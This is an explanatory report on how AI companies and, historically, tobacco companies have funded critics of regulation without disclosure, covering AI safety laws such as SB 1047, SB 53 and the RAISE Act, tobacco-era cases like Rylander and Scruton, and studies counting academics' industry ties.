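# Undisclosed industry funding of critics of AI safety regulation: how it works, how to find it and how to report it

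## What counts as undisclosed funding, and who the critics are

Undisclosed industry funding is money or another benefit that a person or group receives from a company with a stake in AI safety rules and does not mention when arguing against those rules. The company may develop AI or invest in firms that do. The recipient is typically someone the audience trusts because they seem independent, such as a professor writing in a newspaper. Tobacco companies paid critics of regulation in this way for decades. It is much harder to say how often AI companies do so, and the answer depends a good deal on definitions that are easily confused.

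### The rules and institutes in dispute

AI safety regulation means laws and official testing that aim to prevent serious harm from AI, above all from "frontier" models, the most capable ones of their time. One of the loudest fights over it was about California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut their models down, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state and protects whistleblowers, according to the California governor's office in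 *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, from 1 January 2027 the act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

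The European Union's AI Act is much broader. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a larger set of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

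Critics also object to the government institutes that test models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year and examines leading models before and after release. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes the American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

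Anyone searching for a critic's writing about either body needs its old names. The British one was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), renamed it to stress dangers such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. CAISSI also began as the AI Safety Institute. FedScoop reported that the commerce secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It took its present name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA.

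### Who objects

A critic is anyone who argues in public against one of these measures, or for a weaker version of it. Many of the most prominent critics of SB 1047 were companies and investors acting under their own names, so their interests were already public. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* covers letters to lawmakers from Meta, Google and Microsoft, and another from the startup incubator Y Combinator that more than 130 founders signed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the technology trade group Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill. After the governor vetoed it, CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him in a public statement.

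Academics took both sides on SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who is about as well known, opposed it, as did a group of researchers at Caltech. In Europe, the legal scholar Raposo argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act overregulates, that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that its 2026 amendments were more cosmetic than real.

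Someone who opposes one bill may still support regulation. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He then convened a working group with Li as one of its three leaders. The group endorsed no particular bill, but SB 53 enacts its recommendations, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills. Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047, therefore helped shape SB 53, and a file that lists Li simply as "anti-regulation" would be wrong.

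### The terms, and an invented professor

A tie is any payment, job, shareholding, grant, gift or collaboration that links a person or group to a company. Calling something a tie does not imply wrongdoing. Britain's testing institute, the AI Security Institute, advertises such ties among its senior people. It says on its website that its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and that its chair has a background as a technology investor.

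A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could affect a judgement that others rely on. The term describes the position someone is in, though people often take it as a charge of bias. The conflict exists even if they are right that the money never influenced them. Some ties are too small or too old to create a conflict, such as a single lecture fee paid fifteen years ago by a company that has since closed.

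A tie is undisclosed when it does not appear in the text, testimony or post itself, even if a reader could find it elsewhere. It is concealed when someone has deliberately kept it from the audience, so calling a tie concealed requires evidence of intent. It is disclosable when the venue's rules require the author or speaker to state it. These rules differ between venues, so a tie can be undisclosed without breaking any of them.

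Suppose a law professor, Margaret Tindall, publishes a newspaper op-ed against a bill that would require AI developers to commission safety audits. She argues that small firms could not afford the audits. In what follows, her argument stays the same, and only her finances and what she discloses about them change.

If Tindall has no tie to any company with a stake in the bill, she has nothing to disclose. She may still be wrong, stubborn or surrounded by friends who agree with her, but none of these counts as undisclosed funding.

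If an AI company pays her $40,000 a year for advice and her op-ed discloses this at the end, she has a conflict of interest, but readers know about it and can discount her view as much as they think fit. Ion Stoica was in roughly this position in The Markup's report on SB 1047. The reporter introduced him as a Berkeley professor and a cofounder of Databricks, an AI company, and then gave his prediction that open-source models from overseas would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed.

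If Tindall's op-ed left out the sentence about her consultancy, the tie would be undisclosed even if her university web page still listed it, because very few newspaper readers look up the author's CV. It would not be concealed, since she published it herself. The omission could be innocent, for example if the editor never asked or cut the line for space. Whether she broke a rule would depend on the newspaper's policy. Complaints about disclosure often concern omissions like this one, as did the complaint about one academic's op-ed against SB 1047 in 2024.

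Finally, suppose the company's contract forbids Tindall to name it, and she signs, leaves the work off her web page and publishes her piece. This is concealment, and the contract is the evidence for it. The clause is still worth reading closely, because consultants routinely promise to protect a client's business information, which is different from promising to hide who the client is. The editor who ran the piece may not have known about the tie. An investigator who never sees the contract can't distinguish Tindall from a professor with no tie to the company, so an investigator whose search finds nothing can say at most "we found no tie".

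Tindall has the same conflict of interest in every version where the company pays her. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, but it lets her readers take it into account.

### Why readers ask who pays

Tindall's income matters because most readers cannot check her claim about audit costs. A legislator voting on a technical bill will often reason that a competent person with nothing to gain has studied it and thinks it is bad. The legislator is then treating Tindall's independence as part of the evidence.

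An invented example shows how much a critic's independence matters. An independent expert would oppose 80 out of 100 bad bills and 20 out of 100 good ones. A reader who starts at even odds and learns that she opposes this bill should now think it 80 per cent likely to be bad. A company spokesman might oppose 95 out of 100 bad bills and 90 out of 100 good ones, because opposing them is the job. His opposition should move the same reader only from 50 per cent to about 51. A reader who mistakes him for an independent expert will therefore be far too confident that the bill is bad, even if every sentence in his op-ed is true. Applying this example to paid experts assumes that payment turns them into something close to spokesmen. Researchers have studied how far it does so, but mostly in other industries.

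A reader can often test an argument without knowing anything about the person who made it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published such a test of the case against SB 1047. Opponents, including the Caltech group, had objected that developers could not guarantee a model's safety, but the bill at that point asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. Y Combinator had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but perjury in California requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false. Li's objection had more merit. She had warned that requiring a shutdown switch would kill open-source AI, since developers cannot control a model once they have released it for download. The bill's wording on this was inconsistent, and legislators later narrowed the requirement to models that the developer controls.

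These points could be settled by reading the bill, without anyone's financial records. The article ends with a note that "a diverse array of funders" supports Brookings, but it doesn't name them. That omission doesn't weaken its comparison of the critics' claims with the bill.

Forecasts are harder to check than claims about what a bill's text contains. Nobody could check Stoica's prediction about overseas models when he made it, and nobody ever will, because SB 1047 never became law. Readers have little to judge such a prediction by except the forecaster's record and position, so an undisclosed company tie does more damage there than it would with a claim about the bill's text.

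### Limits of the subject, and the order of work

For most critics of AI regulation, nobody has produced evidence of a hidden sponsor. Someone with no money at stake could easily hold many of their objections, for instance that legislators are regulating a technology too early. Companies also do much of their work to influence the law openly, as with the letters against SB 1047, which may deserve criticism for their accuracy but not for secrecy.

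Nor do all AI companies oppose regulation. Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. One change it asked for meant that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred, which in the judgement of Brookings significantly weakened the bill. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money, ABC News reported. A professor who held Anthropic shares and praised a safety bill would owe readers the same sentence that Tindall owes them. The same goes for institutions. New York is setting up a centre where 80 researchers will test AI systems independently of the companies, as described in CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. It has $55 million in donations and capital behind it, according to The Paypers, and people who rely on its findings may reasonably want to know who the donors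 are. (The "sponsors" of a bill in California are a separate thing. They are the groups that promote it, in the case of SB 53 Encode AI and two others, and the word implies no payment.)

An investigation of a possible hidden tie works best if it starts with how companies have paid critics before and which intermediaries they used, because these patterns suggest where to look. The investigator then checks the venue's rules, which determine whether an omission was a breach, and searches the records. If the search finds a tie, the next step is to judge what it shows about the critic's argument. Reporting comes last, and it includes putting the findings to the person and printing the reply. Investigators who start by searching for ties to someone whose views they already dislike can end up reporting a disclosed tie as a secret, such as a consultancy that a professor lists on her own web page.

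## How the tobacco industry paid its critics of regulation, and how this came out

Historians know far more about the tobacco industry's payments to critics of regulation than about most other industries', because American lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal letters, budgets and memos. In the 1950s and 1960s the companies disputed the evidence that smoking harms smokers. From the 1970s they disputed the evidence that it harms people nearby, and in the 1980s they also hired economists to argue against cigarette taxes. Their methods hardly changed in that time, according to Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report. (Bero's own work had money from the American Cancer Society and a University of California tobacco programme, as the chapter's first footnote discloses.)

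### The research committee and the lawyers

By late 1953 scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer firmly enough to threaten the tobacco companies' business. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm, persuaded the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies that sponsoring science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund scientists. The companies said publicly that they were paying for objective research into smoking and health.

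The committee's name made it clear who was paying, but the companies' aims were harder to see. Helmut Wakeham, head of research at Philip Morris, told his chief executive that they wanted "evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that cigarettes cause disease. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". *Philip Morris assigned secret grants to Swedish professor* (Tallmo, 2002) quotes both memos.

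Lawyers strongly influenced which research the industry funded. Bero found that two law firms with tobacco clients, Covington & Burling and Jacob & Medinger, chose some projects and paid for them directly. Most of the industry's research had no independent scientific review, and the companies chose it for its potential to protect them. Some of the law firms' projects were on genetic factors in lung disease, or on the health effects of stress and low-protein diets. Even a sound study of this kind could help a company in court, because it gave the defence another possible cause of illness to present to a jury.

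Using lawyers also helped keep the research secret, because plaintiffs often cannot obtain a company's communications with its lawyers. At the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, the legal department controlled who saw internal scientific reports. In 1986 its corporate counsel, J. K. Wells, advised that the parent group should "cease producing information" abroad that might help people suing the company.

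### An institute and a network of scientists

Second-hand smoke threatened sales because it gave governments a reason to ban smoking at work. In 1994 Philip Morris noted that the quit rate rose from 5 to 21 per cent when smokers worked in smoke-free places, according to *the tobacco economists network* (2020), a series of blog posts based on the industry's documents. The polling firm Roper had told the Tobacco Institute in 1978 that its best long-run answer was credible medical evidence that second-hand smoke did no harm.

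In 1988 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) to fund studies of indoor air. Readers who saw its name on a paper would probably not have thought of cigarettes. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes how CIAR funded research that played down the effect of smoke on people in inner-city housing. A draft CIAR document from 1997 justified the research partly on public health grounds, because asthma was becoming more common and could kill. But at the same time Philip Morris was collecting studies that attributed children's symptoms to damp, infections, heredity or gas cookers, to use as talking points against the argument that smoke at home was dangerous.

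The companies also recruited scientists directly. At a meeting in London on 17 February 1988, Philip Morris proposed a team in each key country, organised by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. The teams would review the literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive", according to the meeting notes. Industry insiders called these recruits "Whitecoats". SourceWatch's *Whitecoats*, an entry in a campaigning wiki, distinguishes them from the consultants who worked for the industry fairly openly.

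*A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* reports that Covington & Burling paid the consultants in that region. The companies encouraged them to seek research assignments from government bodies, which made them look more credible, and publicised their views through conferences, media tours and newspaper columns. The consultants attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990. To audiences, these scientists seemed to have reached their doubts independently. Barnoya and Glantz (2003) described similar regional programmes as parts of one worldwide strategy.

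### Professors of economics

Campaigners for higher cigarette taxes argued that smokers should cover what smoking cost society, such as medical bills and lost work. The Tobacco Institute wanted economists to answer them. Its 1984 plan called for "a group of individuals who we can call upon regularly to testify", do research and talk to the media, according to an entry in SourceWatch. The organisers were Robert Tollison, an economics professor at George Mason University in Virginia, and James Savarese, a consultant who worked with the public relations firm Ogilvy & Mather. They began with a handful of economists, called the Committee on Taxation and Economic Growth, and then set out to recruit at least one in every state, according to SourceWatch's *Economists' network*. The money went through a research centre at George Mason, according to SourceWatch's *Cash for Comments Economists Network*.

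The Institute chose each op-ed's subject and gave an economist one or more local newspapers to aim for. Ogilvy & Mather corrected the drafts, at least in 1985, and the Institute's lawyers had to clear them. The economist then submitted the piece under his own name and university title, and could earn a bonus by contacting his local legislators. The fees were up to $3,000 for a published op-ed, $10,000 for a hearing and $40,000 for a scientific paper, according to *the tobacco economists network*. At least 27 members took part in hearings. The economists consistently failed to mention that the industry was paying them, so readers and legislators saw them only as professors, often from a nearby university.

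In 1995 the organisers, Tollison and Savarese, were still looking for work and offered the industry a paper on the social costs of smoking for $27,500. It would appear as a George Mason working paper, and they would then turn it into an op-ed for a national newspaper. For another $35,000 they would write an attack on a report by the research organisation RAND, with no original research. Twenty economists would try to place op-eds in the districts of key members of Congress. This was a sales pitch, so it is better evidence of how the network operated than of what the industry bought.

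Most of these economists probably believed what they wrote. They favored free markets, and many would have opposed a cigarette tax without being paid. The Institute may have gotten much of its benefit by paying people who already agreed with it to say so more often and in the right places. It even left some passages it disliked in their work. But *the tobacco economists network* accuses some members of defending arguments they knew were flawed and of putting their names to reports the industry had written.

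Estimates of the network's size run from the 42 professors its organisers claimed in 1985 to about 130 over its lifetime. A name on one of its lists is weak evidence of payment. On its own list, the Institute marked the economists who had testified or written op-eds about smoking in public places, and noted that the others "may be briefed". Yoram Barzel, an economist whom the Institute had listed early on, turned down all its approaches, though it kept quoting his papers. SourceWatch is openly hostile to the economists, and it discloses that an anti-smoking foundation paid for its tobacco pages from 2006 to 2009. A careful reader would check the documents SourceWatch cites before repeating its claims about any one professor.

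The industry sometimes did the expert's writing itself. In 1983 and 1986 the International Advertising Association published two versions of a report, edited by a marketing professor, which concluded that bans on tobacco advertising had not significantly reduced smoking. Davis found from company documents and court testimony that British American Tobacco had ghost-written both versions (*British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, 2008). The Tobacco Institute helped arrange for the professor to present the findings to Congress and the media.

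### Ragnar Rylander

Ragnar Rylander (1935–2016) was a professor of environmental medicine in Gothenburg who also did research at the University of Geneva. He began working for Philip Morris in 1972. The company had recently bought INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, through a Swiss subsidiary that hid the connection. According to OxySuisse's *The Rylander case*, Rylander visited the laboratory and passed its results to Philip Morris in the United States, so that the laboratory and the company never had to deal with each other directly. OxySuisse is a Swiss anti-smoking group whose president, Pascal Diethelm, was one of the two men Rylander later sued. The group also says that INBIFO found in the 1980s that second-hand smoke was more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale, and that the laboratory never published this in a scientific journal.

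A search for Rylander's name returned nearly 20,000 documents, and Tallmo read a couple of hundred of them. In 1974 Rylander asked Philip Morris to send its funding for the two universities, $10,000 a quarter, to his personal bank account in New York. By 1991 the company was budgeting $150,000 a year for him, with $60,000 as an unrestricted research grant and $90,000 for consultancy. The budget included a note that "he gets paid this amount regardless of what we ask him to do".

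In 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency was compiling a report on passive smoking and took comments from 47 supposedly independent experts. One of them, Rylander, argued that diet was a more important factor than smoke. He sent his comments to Philip Morris for approval before the agency saw them, and asked the company to send its corrections to his private fax machine, not the one at the university.

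The most serious dispute was about a study of respiratory illness in Geneva children. Rylander wrote to Philip Morris in November 1991 that, "after corrections in the data base", he no longer found any correlation between smoke and upper respiratory infections. Researchers routinely correct databases, and the letter alone can't show whether these corrections were honest. Tallmo asked whether Rylander had changed the data themselves or only the way he analysed them. The study, published in 2000, covered 304 children and did not cite a Swiss study of 4,470 children that had found more respiratory illness with more exposure to smoke.

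In 1999 Rylander published a paper in the *European Journal of Public Health* on the diets of women who lived with smokers. He did not disclose that CIAR had paid for the study, though the journal required authors to declare such relationships. Two years earlier he had written to Philip Morris that he avoided appearing with its executives, "to retain as far as possible the image as an independent scientist". The letter is evidence that he deliberately concealed the tie.

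On 29 March 2001 Diethelm and a fellow campaigner, Jean-Charles Rielle, publicly called Geneva the platform of "a scientific fraud without precedent". Rylander sued them for defamation three weeks later (Tallmo, 2004, *Geneva science fraud verdict in English*). He objected to three claims: that the industry had secretly employed him, that he was one of its best-paid consultants, and that he was responsible for the fraud. In May 2002 the Geneva police court accepted that the industry had secretly employed him but found the other two claims unproven, and it fined each man 4,000 Swiss francs. In January 2003 the cantonal appeal court decided that they had also proved the claim about his pay, leaving only the fraud claim unproven, and cut the fines to 1,000 francs.

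The campaigners appealed again. Switzerland's supreme court annulled the judgment in April 2003, calling it "arbitrary", and sent the case back. On 15 December 2003 the cantonal court cleared both men and called Rylander's work at Geneva a scientific fraud without precedent, which was the campaigners' own phrase. The documents had proved the secret employment at the first trial, but defending the word "fraud" took another year and a half.

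Rylander told Tallmo that he had never been "an actual consultant" or signed a consultancy contract, and that Philip Morris had never ordered projects or controlled how he presented data. He said that scientists in Sweden had always worked with industry and that tobacco ties had only recently become a disgrace. Tallmo countered with a letter from December 1972 in which Thomas Osdene, Rylander's main contact at Philip Morris, sent him a copy of "the consultant agreement" for his files. Swissinfo's *Tobacco-funded research goes up in smoke* reports that Rylander stood by his findings during the first trial, and that his lawyer said his only fault was to disagree with the majority. The University of Geneva's first inquiry, in 2001, found no evidence of falsification but judged that his methods were not rigorous enough. The university told its staff to stop taking tobacco money.

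### Roger Scruton

The English philosopher Roger Scruton, who also wrote for newspapers, defended smoking in several articles. In 2000 the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, published his pamphlet attacking the World Health Organization's campaign against tobacco. Scruton did not disclose in the pamphlet that Japan Tobacco was paying him.

The Guardian reported the payments in January 2002, after someone leaked an e-mail that the Scrutons had sent to Japan Tobacco the previous autumn. In the e-mail, which Scruton's wife signed, the couple asked the company to raise their monthly fee from £4,500 to £5,500. In return, Scruton would aim to place an article every two months in one of several leading newspapers and magazines. The Financial Times dropped him as a columnist, and the Wall Street Journal suspended his contributions. The Institute of Economic Affairs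 said it would start asking authors to declare their interests.

Scruton replied that the e-mail was stolen and that he had never concealed his connection with the company. The pamphlet didn't disclose the connection, but the e-mail, which offers articles for a fee, doesn't quite prove that he concealed it. It also doesn't show that the company dictated his opinions, which he could easily have held without the money.

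### How the arrangements came out

Whistle-blowers began circulating internal tobacco documents in the mid-1990s. In 1998 the companies settled a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield, and then a larger case with the attorneys general of 46 states. These settlements made millions more documents public, in an online archive that grew to about 40 million pages within a few years. The larger settlement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and CIAR. In 2006 an American judge barred the companies from recreating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

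| Arrangement | Began | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' role in industry research | From 1954 | Whistle-blowers in the mid-1990s, then the 1998 archive | Up to about 40 years |
| Rylander's work for Philip Morris | 1972 | Campaigners using the archive, 2001 | 29 years |
| Ghost-written advertising reports | 1983 | Davis, using the archive and court testimony, 2008 | 25 years |
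| Network of economists | 1984 | 1998 archive | At least 14 years |
| CIAR's internal aims | 1988 | 1998 archive | At least 10 years |
| Second-hand smoke consultants | 1988 | 1998 archive | About 10 years |
| Scruton's payments | About 1999 | Leaked e-mail, 2002 | About 3 years |

Where the table gives 1998, it counts only the time until the documents were released. Someone still had to find and read the relevant ones, and Davis's study came out ten years after the settlement. The archive also has gaps, because lawyers at Brown & Williamson worked to keep scientific reports from plaintiffs, and OxySuisse describes a policy at INBIFO of destroying sensitive documents.

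Bero points out that researchers have no such archive for most industries. Asbestos companies also had to hand over their letters when people sued them, but a company that nobody has sued can keep theirs private. The lack of similar documents about AI companies is therefore only weak evidence that they have not made similar payments. Leaks can fill part of the gap. *Keep it a secret*, for example, used leaked documents to argue that Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate still exploit science for profit.

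### What recurred, and what outsiders could have noticed

These arrangements had several features in common, though not every case had all of them:

- The money usually went through an intermediary, such as a law firm, a university centre or a research body with a neutral name. In the 1990s R. J. Reynolds paid a George Mason economist for two books through the Atlas Network, a free-market organisation, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Atlas Network*. With such a go-between, a recipient could truthfully say that no tobacco company had ever written him a cheque.
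- The sponsor chose the topics. It could leave the findings to the researchers and still get a literature full of diets, genes and damp bedrooms.
- The sponsor helped with the drafting. Lawyers cleared the economists' op-eds, and Philip Morris edited Rylander's comments to a government agency.
- Often no rule obliged the recipient to disclose anything. Newspapers seldom asked, and many journals only tightened their rules later. Rylander's 1999 paper was an exception, because the journal already had a rule and he broke it.

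Outsiders at the time could not see the contracts, but they could have noticed some of the results. The same scientists kept appearing at conferences to cast doubt on the same findings. When Rylander helped to plan a workshop on second-hand smoke in 1982, the organisers left out Takeshi Hirayama and Lawrence Garfinkel, two of the best-known researchers on its link with lung cancer. Professors in different states were writing to their local newspapers about cigarette taxes, although an editor who saw only one of these op-eds had no reason to be suspicious. These signs would not have proved that anyone was being paid, because sincere sceptics also go to conferences and prefer the company of people who agree with them. But the signs would have justified asking the authors who was paying them, and whether any of the money came through a law firm or a research centre.

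People objected to tobacco funding when it was disclosed. In 1996, *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, in *Science*, reported that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had urged researchers to refuse such funding and that two lung journals had stopped accepting papers that depended on it. In October 2004, two posters at a scientific meeting acknowledged Philip Morris money, and the society that ran the meeting had published its objection by mid-December (Hedley, 2004, *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*).

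Some ties to industry are still disclosed only in the studies that a paper cites. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* examined literature reviews paid for by a foundation that Philip Morris International had funded. One review stressed the possible benefits of e-cigarettes and cited studies that British American Tobacco, R. J. Reynolds and other tobacco companies had paid for. The review did not mention who had funded these studies, so a reader could find out only by looking up their funding statements.

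## How AI industry money reaches academics

AI companies have more everyday reasons to pay professors than cigarette makers had. They hire the professors' students, build on their research and compete for their time, and most of the money has nothing to do with regulation. It becomes relevant when a recipient argues against an AI bill. There may be no single office that knows about all the payments, because companies make them in several ways that leave records in different places.

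### The routes, and who knows about them

Research grants and awards are the most visible route. The company usually pays the university, whose research office handles the contract, and the professor lists the award on a CV because it is an honour. Company money can also arrive under a public funder's name. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) mentions a $20 million programme on fairness in AI that Amazon co-sponsored with the US National Science Foundation. A researcher who thanked only the foundation for a grant from this programme would leave out a company with an interest in the findings.

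Fellowships pay for a doctoral student or a young researcher. Companies tend to announce the winners, and the supervisor knows about the fellowship, but the researcher may later drop it from their CV. Abdalla and Abdalla counted even old fellowships as ties to industry, though few people would call one from fifteen years ago a conflict of interest. They think long, friendly contact with a company's outlook can shape a researcher's own without anyone intending it.

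When a company gives academics free computing, no money changes hands, so a university's accounts may not show it. Readers find out if the paper thanks the provider. Academics often depend on such help, since few universities can afford the machines needed for large models. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, quote a think-tank leader who believed that this dependence produces research useful to whoever owns the machines. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that critics of the companies also need access to their systems, because the companies guard them as trade secrets.

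Some gifts in kind go to a whole university. Field (2025) reported in The Verge article *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that Northeastern University's deal with Anthropic gave 50,000 students, teachers and staff access to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It would be unreasonable to treat all 50,000 as having a conflict of interest.

Companies pay consulting fees directly to the academic. Universities commonly ask staff to report outside work but seldom publish the reports, so readers usually depend on the consultant to disclose the work. This makes consulting the easiest route for an outsider to miss. Advisory board seats are similar, except that companies often publish the members' names.

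Some academics hold a university post and a company post at the same time. Both employers know, and the public usually does too, because the company wants the prestige. Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research centre, has had a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia among its faculty. Readers can still miss the company post if the academic lists only the university when signing an article.

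Shares in a start-up are harder to see. People generally know who founded a company, but a private American company does not have to publish who owns how much of it. Outsiders may learn the investors' names only when the company announces them or a journalist reports them. Unlike a grant that a professor has already spent, shares can also change in value with future regulation, so they could become worth more if a bill fails.

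Companies also fund centres, professorships and "teaching buyouts", which pay for a professor to teach less. About a third of the Vector Institute's money has come from industry, and OpenAI funded a journalism ethics initiative at New York University in 2023. The director and the university's fundraisers know the terms, but a junior researcher may know only the name on the payslip and can truthfully say that no company has ever paid them. Some of the tobacco industry's economists could say the same.

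Finally, a university can join an industry alliance. These alliances normally publish their member lists, but a professor at a member university may never have heard of the alliance and gets nothing from it. The university's name still adds credibility to the alliance's letters to lawmakers.

### How common the ties are

Abdalla and Abdalla tried to count the ties in about 2020. They read what the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had put online about their own careers. For each professor, they checked whether any of 14 large technology companies had ever given them a grant or award, paid for any of their doctoral or postdoctoral years, or employed them, even as an intern. In the table, "direct funding" means a grant or award, and "any tie" means at least one of the three.

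| Professors | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes, leaving out unclear cases | Yes, out of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 267: direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| All 267: any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| 135 working on AI: direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| 135 working on AI: any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics: direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
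| 49 with a paper on AI ethics: any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

The figures of 84 and 97 per cent are probably too high, because they leave out everyone whose website gave too little information. A single line about a Google award was enough to count a professor as a "yes", while a "no" required a fairly complete CV, so the unclear group is likely to contain more than its share of people without ties. The share of professors with a tie would be 47 per cent if all the unclear cases were "no" and 91 per cent if all were "yes". Abdalla and Abdalla also treated every published CV as complete, which pushes the figures down.

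The table gives little support to the idea that companies single out ethics researchers. Leaving out unclear cases, 58 per cent of professors with an ethics paper had received direct funding, which is the same as for AI professors in general. One paper was enough to enter the ethics group, so many of its members probably wouldn't call themselves ethicists. (Anyone reusing the data should know that the university-by-university figures for AI professors contain a slip. The Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat those of the ethics group and don't add up to the total.)

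Abdalla and Abdalla also found 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* by academics or people in industry. Ten had at least one author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies. They did not check whether the authors had declared the links. The faculty count shows how common these ties were at four elite universities, but it could not have found hidden ones because every tie in it came from the professors' own web pages.

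The count is now out of date. It was made before Anthropic existed, and it would have missed a professor's shares in a small start-up. Newer figures cover narrower groups. A policy article from July 2025, discussed below, had 20 authors, eight of whom listed a role at a company. They were prominent people who had chosen to write together, so the figure is weak evidence about professors in general. A 2026 audit of social media research compared researchers' ties with their declarations, which Abdalla and Abdalla had not done.

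### What policy experts say about industry influence

Wei and colleagues asked people who work on AI policy how companies try to influence it in the United States. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included two current or former congressional staff, five people from universities and research organisations, and others from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

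Ten interviewees mentioned "academic capture", meaning industry influence over universities and their researchers, compared with 15 who mentioned agenda-setting and 13 who mentioned ordinary advocacy such as private meetings and dinners. The ten picked academic capture as important from a list that already included it, which is much weaker evidence than ten actual cases would be. The sample was also small and not random. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence the companies had.

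A former congressional staffer said that companies can support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Others listed ways to do this, including advisory boards, endowed professorships and teaching buyouts. A professor supported this way makes the same arguments as before, but has more time to write and a better platform than a colleague who disagrees. Asking whether the money changed the professor's mind will miss this selection effect, which probably also benefited the Tobacco Institute in its work with economists.

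An AI ethics researcher described asking a circle of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever had a link to Google DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. So a history of company ties does not predict what someone will say about companies. Wei and colleagues disclose that gifts from supporters of RAND, the research organisation behind their study, paid for the work, but they don't name the supporters.

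### A call for evidence and its authors

In 2024, seventeen researchers published an online article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting measures that are hard to reverse. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that waiting for such evidence can delay the rules that would produce it, such as duties to report problems. They also reported that five of the seventeen researchers had company affiliations that the article didn't list.

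The five were Joelle Pineau, then vice-president for AI research at Meta, and four company founders: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl). In October 2024 the article added a disclaimer that "several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation", and that the piece gave only their personal views. The disclaimer did not name the companies, so a reader would have had to check the careers of all seventeen authors to find them.

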